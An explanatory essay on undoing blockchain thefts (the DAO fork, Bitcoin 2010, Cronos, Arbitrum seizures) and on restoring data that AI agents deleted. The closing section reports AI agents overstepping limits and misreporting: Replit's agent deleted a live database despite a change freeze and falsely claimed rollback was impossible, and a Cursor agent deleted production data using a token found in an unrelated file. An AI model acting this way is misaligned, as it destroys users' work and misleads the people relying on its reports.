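Buterin's notice also proposed a soft fork in which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the stolen coins without reversing anything. The friendly hackers could then return what they had rescued, which was about 0.7 ether for each ether invested.

Miners were to vote on the ban by adjusting the gas limit, the maximum amount of computation in a block. The Ethereum Foundation (2016), the non-profit behind much of the software, published the procedure on 24 June. The ban would start if the limit in block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, was 4 million or less.

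Two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed (2016) described a way to paralyse any miner who enforced the ban. An attacker could submit a program that did a million useless calculations and then interacted with the banned contract. A miner couldn't reliably tell what the program would do without running it, and after running it had to discard the transaction without collecting the fee. The attacker could therefore waste miners' time without paying, and could offer an enormous fee to go to the front of the queue. The Ethereum Foundation's *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), issued the same day, rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high.

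A patch would not have fixed the soft fork's weakness. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) explained that any attempt by miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do has the same weakness. The developers abandoned the soft fork. Without any fork, investors stood to lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on how the contest between the two groups of hackers ended.

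### Emptying the listed accounts

The remaining option was to change the balances themselves. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), published on 15 July, described the plan, and *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) later documented it in Ethereum's official series of specifications.

The developers made a list of accounts containing The DAO, its child DAOs and the accounts that held their extra funds. At the start of block 1,920,000, the new software moved all the ether in those accounts to a refund contract without anyone signing a transaction. The only other rule change required ten blocks to carry the text "dao-hard-fork", which helped computers tell the two versions of the chain apart.

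The refund contract did little more than exchange DAO tokens for ether, at a fixed rate of 1 ether per 100 tokens. A trustee could withdraw only the ether that was not needed to redeem outstanding tokens. Hacking Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016) reviewed the code the day before the fork and found it generally sound, though with fewer safeguards than good practice required.

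The fork took effect on 20 July. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), it moved about 12 million ether, including the coins that the friendly hackers had rescued. Investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether when Buterin published the post later that day.

### Why this was not a rollback

Ethereum's developers made an irregular state change, an edit to balances written into the software without a transaction signed by the owner. They discarded no blocks, and anyone can still look up the theft on today's Ethereum chain. Many accounts wrongly describe a chain rollback, which discards recent blocks and restarts the blockchain from an earlier point, erasing every transaction after it. The Block writes that Ethereum would return to its state before the attack, *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) says it went "back to square one", and *Secure-by-design smart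 contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) claims that the fork invalidated the blocks containing the theft.

The difference mattered a great deal to people who had nothing to do with The DAO. Suppose a shop sold a laptop for 100 ether on 1 July. A rollback to 17 June would have returned the 100 ether to the customer, who would also have kept the laptop. The edit left the sale in place, just as the compensating step in Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example left the other customer's booking in place.

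Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, did have a true rollback. In August 2010, its software checked that no payment in a transaction was negative, but not that the payments added up to an amount it could store. On the 15th, somebody created two payments of 92.2 billion bitcoin each, in a system meant to produce only 21 million coins in total. The sum overflowed and became a negative number, which passed the check, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin v0.3.10* (2010). Bitcoin's creator, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, warned users not to trust any transaction from then on.

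Corrected software was ready within five hours of the discovery, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. Computers that installed it rejected block 74,638, which contained the impossible payments, and began a new chain from the block before. The correction only tightened the rules, so unpatched computers still accepted the new chain as valid. Bitcoin's software follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, so those computers switched to the new chain when it overtook the old one at block 74,691, and Bitcoin did not split permanently.

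| | Bitcoin, August 2010 | Ethereum, July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Under 19 hours | 33 days |
| Record of the original act | No longer on the main chain | Still on the chain |
| Other people's later transactions | Lost unless miners included them again | Unaffected |
| Result | One chain | Two chains |

The figure of under 19 hours comes from Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010). A rollback after 33 days would have undone a month of ordinary business on Ethereum. The edit avoided that, but it was workable only because the stolen ether was still in accounts the developers could list. If the attacker had sold it to thousands of buyers, the developers would have had to take it from those buyers or create new ether at the expense of every other holder.

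### The vote

Before the fork, the Ethereum Foundation polled ether holders through Carbonvote, a website that gave one vote per ether. About 87% of the votes were in favour, but only 5.5% of all ether took part, according to Osterrieder. The yes votes represented less than 5% of the currency. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) gives the exact share as 87.28% but mistakenly describes the voters as holders of DAO tokens.

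Bitcoin Magazine criticised the Carbonvote poll because it lasted less than 24 hours and the organisers announced it only in a blog post and on Twitter and Reddit. Buterin had earlier called Carbonvote an informal way to gauge opinion. Investors in The DAO who held ether outside it could vote on their own refund.

Because of the result, Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, adopted the fork by default. Users who updated without thinking about it joined the fork, while opponents had to start the program with a special instruction to opt out.

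Roughly 85% of miners followed the fork, by Buterin's count. The Block mistakes this figure for the result of the vote. The miners' choice is better evidence of support than the vote, since they had to decide where to use their equipment, but it is still an imperfect measure of opinion. A miner who disliked the fork still had good reason to follow it if most others did, because coins on an abandoned chain might be worthless.

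*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as a rapid emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified by adopting it. This seems right, since the small group wrote the change and set the default but could not have forced anyone to accept the new coins.

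### Repair by consent

Supporters argued that the attacker had exploited a mistake and that the community was entitled to correct it. Investors had not intended to let anyone withdraw the same share repeatedly. The remedy was also unusually precise, because it took ether only from The DAO and its offshoots and returned it to the people who had paid it in.

Ethereum was less than a year old, and the attacker had about 5% of all ether. The developers already planned to replace miners with validators, whose influence would depend on how many coins they held. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* points out that anyone with that much ether would have become extremely influential under the new system. Letting the attacker keep the ether would therefore have given them lasting power over everyone else's transactions.

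The best argument for the fork is that it didn't force anyone to join. When a court or a bank reverses a payment, people who disagree have to live with the result. Ethereum users who disagreed could refuse the new software and keep using the old ledger, where they still owned all their coins. Some did, which makes the tiny turnout less damning than it would be in an ordinary election.

### Code as law

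Opponents of the fork named the old chain Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence, published on 13 August (Ethereum Classic, 2016), pointed out that Ethereum had advertised applications that run exactly as programmed, without fraud, censorship or third-party interference. If most users could move the attacker's ether without a signature, they could move anyone's, so a key would protect its owner's ether only as long as most users allowed it. The declaration also questioned who could decide right and wrong for users around the world with different laws and beliefs. Its rules allow software changes for technical upgrades but never to reverse a transaction.

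People with no sympathy for the attacker can still make this objection. A ledger that protects only people the majority likes doesn't protect a dissident or an unpopular business, who may have chosen a blockchain because banks had turned them away.

*Thoughts on The DAO Hack* pointed out that The DAO had no written specification apart from its code, so nobody could point to a document that the attacker had violated. The post suggested that if the attacker had lost money through a mistake in the same code, the developers would happily have kept the money. For a similar reason, the Singapore judges later held Quoine to its promise that trades were irreversible, although they had a contract in ordinary language to read.

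The fork has not led to many more edits on Ethereum, although opponents had also feared it would. Osterrieder calls it the only edit of its kind in the chain's history, and Ethereum's developers refused to reverse the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, which was far larger in dollars. But the original decision looks less fair because later victims have had no such rescue. The DAO's investors got their money back partly because there were so many of them and so much of the currency was at stake.

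### The two chains afterwards

Anyone who owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned the same amount on both chains, as ETH on the new one and ETC on the old one. The Ethereum Foundation committed its resources to the new chain. Poloniex was the first major exchange to list ETC, followed by Kraken and others, according to Ethereum Classic (2025), and miners returned to the old chain once there was a market for its coins.

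After the split, both chains accepted the same signatures, so anyone could copy a transaction from one chain and submit it to the other. Someone who sold 100 ETC could also lose 100 ETH if the buyer resubmitted the transfer on the Ethereum chain. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, advised users to separate their coins with a special contract. Ethereum Classic's declaration blamed the developers for leaving out protection against such copying and said that exchanges and thousands of users had lost ether as a result.

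The fork did not undo the theft on the old chain. The attacker's child DAO still held its 3.6 million coins there, now called ETC, and the friendly hackers still held the coins they had rescued. According to Ethereum Classic's own hostile account, the hackers tried to sell a large quantity of the rescued coins, and Poloniex froze their funds.

Ethereum Classic refused to edit its ledger, but attackers still rewrote parts of it in 2020 through three "51% attacks". In such an attack, someone with most of a chain's mining power secretly builds a longer version of the chain, then publishes it to replace the recent blocks. This lets the attacker erase a payment and spend the coins again. A small chain is more vulnerable because the attacker needs less equipment to outpace its miners. By April 2026, Sirer put the total value of Ethereum Classic's coins at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. Its supporters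 still defend the decision not to edit the ledger. Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, calls "code is law" a moral commitment, made when others rewrote history "to protect the few".

### The unclaimed ether

The refund contract returned only part of what some investors had paid. The price of DAO tokens had risen from 1 to 1.5 ether per 100 tokens towards the end of the sale. Investors who paid the highest price got 1 ether per 100 tokens from the contract and had to claim the other 0.5 separately, which many never did. By January 2026, about 70,500 ether of these overpayments remained, along with 4,600 ether in a wallet for difficult cases, according to Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026).

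Soon after the fork, the people looking after this money announced in a blog post that anything unclaimed after 31 January 2017 would go towards making smart contracts safer. According to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*, they then apparently forgot about it for nine years, until a researcher who uses the name Fade came across the post.

The new fund planned to stake 69,420 of the ether, locking the coins up with validators to earn income. It could then pay for security work out of the income and leave most of the original coins available to their owners. In spring 2026, it put 500 ether, then worth about $1.09 million, into its first round of grants, according to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026). The price of ether has since fallen, and Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime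 wave*, valued the fund's 75,000 ether at $116 million in November, about half the January figure.

The main refund contract also still pays 1 ether per 100 tokens. Griff Green, one of the friendly hackers of 2016, told Unchained that people were still contacting him with claims.

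## Blockchain reversals and refusals since 2016

Sixteen months after the DAO fork, someone accidentally locked up more than 513,000 ether. Ethereum's users refused to release it with another fork, and in 2025 they also declined to reverse what was then the largest theft of ether. Smaller networks have been more willing to intervene, because a few operators can agree on a change within hours.

### Parity's frozen wallets

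Parity, a software company, made shared wallets that needed several people's approval to spend money. To save on fees, 587 of these wallets relied on the same smart contract, called a library, for the code that made payments. Parity had left the library without an owner. On 6 November 2017, a user called devops199 claimed ownership, apparently while experimenting, and then triggered the library's self-destruct function. The wallets still held their ether, worth about $150 million, but they no longer had the code to spend it.

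Unfreezing the Parity wallets would have been easier than undoing the DAO theft, because there was no thief to race against, the ether had not moved, and everyone knew which wallets were affected. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon of Parity published EIP-999, a proposal to restore a corrected copy of the library at the old address without changing anyone's balance. In a vote weighted by ether, about 55% opposed it and 39% supported it, and the developers didn't adopt it.

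Opponents saw the loss as the result of one company's faulty product, which other users had no duty to repair. Some also distrusted the beneficiaries, since the largest was the foundation behind Polkadot, a competing blockchain led by Parity's co-founder Gavin Wood. The record was complete and the ether could have been recovered, but it stayed where it was because too few people supported recovering it.

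### Why Ethereum could not rescue Bybit

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about 400,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so staff who thought they were signing a routine payment signed a change that gave the hackers control of the wallet.

Some traders called for a rollback. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developer meetings, explained on X the next day why it wouldn't work. Ethereum had not malfunctioned. The transaction had valid signatures, and nothing in the software distinguished it from one Bybit had intended.

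Beiko also pointed out that the DAO's attacker had to wait about a month to move the stolen ether, while Bybit's hackers could move theirs at once. Developers need days or weeks to write an irregular state change, test it and persuade thousands of independent operators to install it. By then, the hackers would have moved the ether out of the accounts that the change targeted.

A rollback would not have needed a list, but it would have erased everyone's transactions since the theft. Many of those were tied to transactions outside Ethereum, which the rollback could not have reversed. If someone had sold ether to an exchange and withdrawn the dollars, the rollback would have returned the ether to the seller but not the dollars to the exchange. There were far more such connections in 2025 than in 2016, so even a perfectly executed rollback would have created new victims.

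Bybit used loans and purchases to replace the missing ether within three days, so its customers could still withdraw their money. Two months after the theft, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said less than 4% of the stolen funds had been frozen.

### Flow changes its mind

Flow, a blockchain known for digital basketball collectibles, came close to a rollback in December 2025. On the 27th, an attacker exploited a flaw in its software to create counterfeit tokens and took about $3.9 million out of the network. The validators stopped the chain, and the Flow Foundation, which supports the network, proposed restarting it from a point before the attack. This would have erased about six hours of transactions.

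The objection came from people who ran bridges. A bridge lets users move money between blockchains by accepting it on one chain and paying out an equivalent amount on another. Suppose Alice sends $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum through a bridge, and Flow is then rolled back to before the transfer. She has her $1,000 on Flow again and keeps the $1,000 that the bridge paid her on Ethereum, so the bridge has lost $1,000. If Bob moved $1,000 the other way, the rollback erases his money on Flow while the bridge still holds his deposit on Ethereum, and its operators have to work out that they owe him a refund.

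Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge deBridge, said the foundation had not consulted his firm and warned that the rollback could do more damage than the attack. The rollback would not have hurt the attacker much, because the attacker had already moved the $3.9 million through bridges to other chains.

The foundation dropped the plan within two days. Flow restarted from the last block before the halt, preserving all legitimate transactions. It restricted the accounts that had received counterfeit tokens until the tokens could be destroyed. This was slower and more complicated than a rollback, but it put the burden on a small number of suspicious accounts instead of on everyone who had used the network that night.

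### Cronos erases two hours

Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, carried out a rollback after an attack on Tectonic on 30 August 2026. Tectonic is a lending program whose customers deposit one token as security and borrow a smaller value of others. The attacker deposited $5 million, then used borrowed money to push up the price of Tectonic's own thinly traded token, TONIC, to nearly 300 times its starting level. Tectonic's software used that price to value the security, so the attacker could borrow $120.4 million against almost worthless tokens.

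The times below come from Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026). Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, had copied the chain until four seconds before the halt.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:38:56 | The attacker begins inflating the security |
| 12:49:39 | The attacker borrows everything available in nine Tectonic markets |
| 12:52:54 | The attacker starts sending money to Ethereum |
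| 14:31:24 | The last batch leaves |
| 14:32:47 | The validators stop the chain |
| 23:49 | The chain restarts from one second before the attack |

The rollback discarded 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. According to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), Cronos said $9.19 million had already left the chain. That is 7.6% of the $120.4 million, and the rollback reversed the remaining $111.2 million. Bitquery found only $8.3 million on Ethereum, which would make the share 6.9%.

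This was an excellent result compared with wire fraud or the Bybit theft, though it could have been better. Cronos's team spotted the attack about 36 minutes after it happened, but more than an hour passed before the validators stopped the chain. The attacker kept sending money out until 83 seconds before the halt.

Cronos's validators could not recover the rest by voting, because they control only Cronos's own ledger, which Ethereum's computers don't use. Those computers had recorded ordinary payments from a bridge to the attacker, and the payments remained valid after Cronos erased the deposits that prompted them. By 3 September, the attacker had sent most of the ether to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes coins from many people to hide where they came from.

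Tectonic's depositors probably don't bear that loss. Bitquery reports that Tectonic's markets had all their funds back after the restart, including $54.2 million in a pool that the attacker had left with three cents. If the depositors have all their money and the attacker has $9.19 million, the loss must fall on the bridges that paid out, or on whoever backs them, as in Alice's case. A week after the attack, Cronos was still settling accounts with bridges and exchanges.

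### The price of a rollback

Cronos called the rollback a hard decision that weighed the finality users expect against the funds at risk. It said that restarting the chain without restoring the old balances would have left the attacker in control of the borrowed money. That is true, but a rollback wasn't the only alternative. Flow had restricted particular accounts, and Ethereum had edited particular balances in 2016. According to Bitquery's list, the attacker's $111.2 million was at only seven addresses on Cronos.

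A targeted edit would have been more complicated than the short list suggests. The attacker had put about $60 million into a shared trading pool, where it was mixed with other people's money, and had sold other stolen tokens to whoever was buying. Hundreds of bystanders had also traded. In the 17 minutes around the price surge, one TONIC pool handled 638 trades from 236 addresses, only three of them the attacker's. Deciding which of those trades to honour could have taken weeks. The rollback avoided that decision by cancelling them all, along with every unrelated payment in the same two hours.

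The restart also cancelled the attacker's losses. The $5 million deposit had arrived on Cronos the day before, so the restart put it back in the attacker's account. The attacker recovered this original stake and kept the money that had escaped.

The rollback also erased the two transactions at the centre of the attack from Cronos, so anyone who wants to study them has to rely on copies that outsiders made before the restart. A bank that reverses a payment, by contrast, normally keeps a record of both the payment and the reversal.

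Rollbacks on other chains have erased more history. Harmony's erased over 109,000 transactions, and Zano's went back about a month. Ethereum avoided a rollback of roughly that length in 2016 by editing specific accounts instead. That would be hard to do on Zano, which hides the amounts and parties in its transactions.

Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't rewind their blockchains as Cronos did. Bitcoin did so in 2010, when it was tiny. The software is now a smaller obstacle than the number of independent people who would have to agree and the amount of outside business that would already have relied on the erased blocks.

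### Arbitrum takes back 30,766 ether

In April 2026, Arbitrum reversed part of a theft without rolling anything back. Arbitrum One is a "layer 2" network, a second blockchain that handles transactions cheaply and regularly posts records of them to Ethereum. Holders of its token govern it through an organisation called Arbitrum DAO, which is unrelated to the 2016 fund. In an emergency, a 12-member Security Council can change the network's core software if nine members sign.

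The theft began at Kelp DAO on 18 April. Kelp issued a token called rsETH, which represented ether that its customers had locked up to earn income. Its bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that tokens on one chain were backed by ether on another. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) explains that the attacker got the verifier to approve a false message and obtained 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attacker then used the tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million of ether from Aave and other lending programs, and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum.

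There the attacker left 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, in one account for more than two days while the council decided whether to act. Griff Green, a council member who had helped rescue The DAO's ether ten years before, wrote of "countless hours of debates". Law enforcement also gave the council information about the attacker's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*.

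Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the seizure worked. Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum through a smart contract called the inbox, which normally records who sent each one. The council did three things in a single transaction:

1. it replaced the inbox's code with a version that could send a message as if it came from any address;
2. it sent a message in the name of the attacker's address, ordering a transfer of the ether to an account that only Arbitrum DAO can unlock;
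3. it put the original code back.

The three steps could only succeed or fail together, like one of Gray's transactions, so the extra power existed only during that operation. Arbitrum kept running throughout and discarded no blocks. The original theft remained on the record, and no other user's balance changed.

Arbitrum's post dates the seizure to 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on 21 April, while The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) gives 20 April. The discrepancy is probably a time-zone error. At 11:26 p.m. on 20 April in New York, it was already 21 April in Universal Time, and the post may have combined the local time with the later date.

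### Nine signatures

Many users thanked the council on Arbitrum's forum, but several were uneasy about the power it had shown. Robby Greenfield, who supported the seizure, pointed out that the council could impersonate any address, not only a thief's. The code was removed afterwards, but nine members could add it again at any time. Others noted that Arbitrum had published no rules on when the council may take someone's money, who may ask it to, or how soon a vote must follow.

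Defenders replied that the council's emergency powers were public knowledge, and that the attacker would have moved the ether long before a full vote could finish. The council had only put the ether where nobody could move it without a vote, and had not decided who should get it.

I think that should read as a good defence of this seizure and a weaker one of the arrangement. 

Nine people can still take anyone's balance, and a user whose money they seized by mistake would have to persuade other token holders to vote for its return. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen money to the wrong address, and that the address's innocent owner could then have a claim against whoever received the money, and possibly against the people who moved it.

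### The families with judgments against North Korea

Arbitrum DAO planned to give the ether to DeFi United, a relief fund set up by Aave, Kelp and other projects to cover the losses. In the vote that The Block reported on 8 May, 90.96% of voting power supported the release and most of the rest abstained. By then, other people had claimed the money.

They were families who had won damages against North Korea in American courts for killings and other attacks, but had never been paid. In *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the release, Charlie Gerstein posted a court notice forbidding Arbitrum DAO to move the ether. The notice lists three judgments, from 2010, 2015 and 2016, which add up to about $877 million before interest. The seized ether would cover about 8% of that.

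The families argued that North Korea's Lazarus Group had carried out the Kelp theft, so the ether was North Korean property and they could collect it. Aave's company went to court to have the notice lifted. Its founder, Stani Kulechov, said that "a thief does not own what he steals", and the company added that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement.

The families answered that the attacker had defrauded Aave, not robbed it, according to Coin Insider's *North Korea Terror Victims Say Aave Was Defrauded, Not Robbed*. The distinction matters in American law. A thief generally gets no title to stolen goods, but someone who tricks an owner into handing goods over can get a title that lasts until the owner cancels it, which might give that person's creditors something to seize. Aave's software did hand over the ether as a loan, because it accepted worthless tokens as good security. The families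 added that DeFi United had already raised about $330 million, so Aave's users had another source of repayment.

On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the vote and the transfer of the ether to Aave's company, but the freeze would still apply to the ether after the transfer. yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the company agreed to obey the notice as if the families had served it on the company directly. The judge did not decide who owns the ether or whether the families must post the $300 million bond that Aave had demanded.

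The families could make this claim only because the council had acted. A New York court could do nothing with the ether while the attacker held the key, but once an identifiable group controlled it, that group could receive court orders, as a bank can.

In 2023 the High Court in England ordered the operator of Oasis, a lending application, to use a weakness in its code to take back stolen money, as Travers Smith recounts. Thieves had taken about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, and a company linked to the trading firm Jump Crypto found some of it in Oasis accounts. The operator had not designed a way to remove customers' money, but the weakness made this possible. Developers who say they can't reverse a transaction may therefore have to show a court that they can't.

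### After the Binance theft

Arbitrum's council used its power again six months later, after hackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, across ten blockchains, on 29 October 2026. Companies that issue dollar tokens can block any account holding them, and they responded fastest. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Together they froze 28% of the stolen total. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

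The next day, the council seized 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from an address linked to the theft. At the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), these were worth about $31 million, or about 0.5% of what Binance had lost. The council could act only on money that the hackers had left on Arbitrum.

Polygon, another network connected to Ethereum, proposed a similar recovery in November. The hard fork would cover five addresses, four linked to security incidents at the betting site Polymarket and one to the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) reports that the fork would disable the keys to those addresses and install a small program at each one. Anybody could then start the program, but it could send the money only to a destination fixed in advance. Polygon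 scheduled a test for 3 December and aimed to make the change on its main network on 10 December.

This design answers part of the objection to Arbitrum's method. Polygon published the addresses and the destinations before acting, and the new software takes effect only if the network's operators install it. Polygon can safely wait several weeks only because it had already blocked the five addresses, so the money can't leave.

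By 1 December, Binance had recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion, or 45% of its loss. The freezes have again led to disputes over who owns the money. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that a judge in Abu Dhabi gave those holding the funds six weeks to hand them over and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. The Arbitrum Foundation is among the organisations affected. The recovered assets will stay in separate accounts until the court decides who owns them.

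## Restoring data that AI agents have deleted or changed

A company whose AI agent deletes a database can restore it without approval from validators or a judge, but it needs a copy that the agent couldn't delete and someone who knows where that copy is. In the best-known incidents, people learned within hours what had happened, and how much data they recovered depended on the copies.

### Replit's rollback

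In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in plain English, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building with it. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's community for people in the business software industry, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters.

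The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and on 19 July he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (reproduced in the AI Incident Database). Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data "manually", which makes it sound as if he had pieced the records together by hand.

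SaaStr attributes the false answer to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent was therefore guessing when it said the data was gone, and the guess was dangerous because backups expire. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had described Replit's rollback feature two months earlier. Neon, the database provider behind the feature, typically kept up to seven days of history. If Lemkin had believed the agent for more than a week, the data might have become unrecoverable.

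Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. The most important change separated the development database from the live one, so that by default the agent could no longer reach live data. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation on rollbacks.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was working in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

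The agent did this with an access token that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

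Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Crane had the exact command and the agent's written list of the safety rules it had broken, but neither contained any of the bookings.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so he restored that. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the past three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

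Crane published his account that day. It drew more than 6.8 million views, and as a result many people know only the version in which the data was lost. PocketOS recovered the data on the Sunday, and both Crane and Cooper confirmed this, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. In October, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) still described the incident as an agent wiping out a company by deleting its code, although the agent had deleted data.

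The data came from a second set of backups, the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer recovered all its data, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens.

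Cooper said his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. It took the rest of the two-day wait to reach someone who knew that the data still existed and had the authority to restore it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms, and PocketOS presumably had to merge Friday's database with whatever the firms had since entered into the old copy.

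### Work that nobody had copied

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. Örn (2026), summarising the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

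TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. It found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Prada's article repeats the story about the agent even though its subheading gives TV4's explanation.

The cause made no difference to what TV4 could restore. TV4 still has the raw footage but lost the edits, so the editors have to cut every episode again. It has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Companies often don't discover that a backup doesn't work until they need it, so they should practise restoring from it before then.

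Another deletion shows how little a list of commands can help. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleted a user's files in July 2025. The agent tried to create a folder, didn't detect that the command had failed, and tried to move the files into it. Because the folder didn't exist, Windows gave each file the same new name, so each one overwrote the one before. The commands showed where each file was supposed to go, but not its contents.

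### Snapshots and delayed deletion

Most of these recoveries rely on snapshots, which preserve data as it stood at a particular moment. A full copy of a large database is slow to make and expensive to store, so many systems use a method called copy-on-write. The snapshot starts as a list of pointers to the existing data. When data changes, the system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. If a database holds 100 gigabytes and 2 gigabytes change each day, a week of daily snapshots takes up about 14 extra gigabytes, while seven full copies would take up 700.

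Neon uses this method for Replit. When a user picks an earlier checkpoint, Neon creates a branch, which is a working version of the database as it stood then. Replit loads the matching version of the app's code. The user can try the old version without changing the live one. If the user decides to roll back, the branch replaces the live database.

Copy-on-write snapshots take up little extra space because they share all unchanged data with the live copy. A company can use a snapshot to restore a deleted table, but because the snapshot depends on the same storage, an agent that deletes the whole volume deletes the snapshot too. The company therefore also needs a copy in another place, protected by a password or token that the agent doesn't have. A standby database that mirrors every change can't serve as this copy because it mirrors deletions as well.

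Providers can also delay deletion. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to the deletion of backups. Like the reversal windows for payments, this one can close before anyone notices the mistake. If an agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and staff who return on Monday can no longer undo the deletion.

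Changes to a database can be harder to notice than its deletion, because the database can go on working. An agent may make small errors in a price list for weeks before anyone complains. By then, if the provider keeps only seven days of history, every copy it has contains errors.

### A wrong price at noon

Old copies become less useful as people continue to work. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, warns that a rollback discards later edits and "any database changes" as well as the mistake. Flow's proposed rollback posed the same problem for bridges.

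Suppose a car rental firm has 200 bookings at noon. Its AI agent is supposed to end an old discount, but it mistakenly cuts the price of 40 bookings from $60 a day to $30. The firm doesn't notice until 5 p.m. By then, staff have taken 25 new bookings and cancelled five old ones. Eight of the 40 customers with the wrong price have seen it online and extended their rentals from two days to four, because four days now cost $120, the same as two days did before. The other 32 haven't looked at their bookings.

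The firm has a perfect copy from noon. It could restore that copy, or it could correct the 40 prices and leave everything else alone:

| | At 5 p.m. | If the firm restores the noon copy | If it corrects only the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bookings with the wrong price | $30 a day | $60 a day | $60 a day |
| 25 new bookings | Present | Gone | Present |
| 5 cancelled bookings | Cancelled | Active again | Cancelled |
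| 8 extended rentals | Four days for $120 | Two days for $120 | Four days for $240 |

Restoring the noon copy would fix the agent's mistake but create 30 new ones. The 25 new customers would arrive to find no record of their bookings, as happened to the customers of Crane's clients, and five cars would still be reserved for people who had cancelled.

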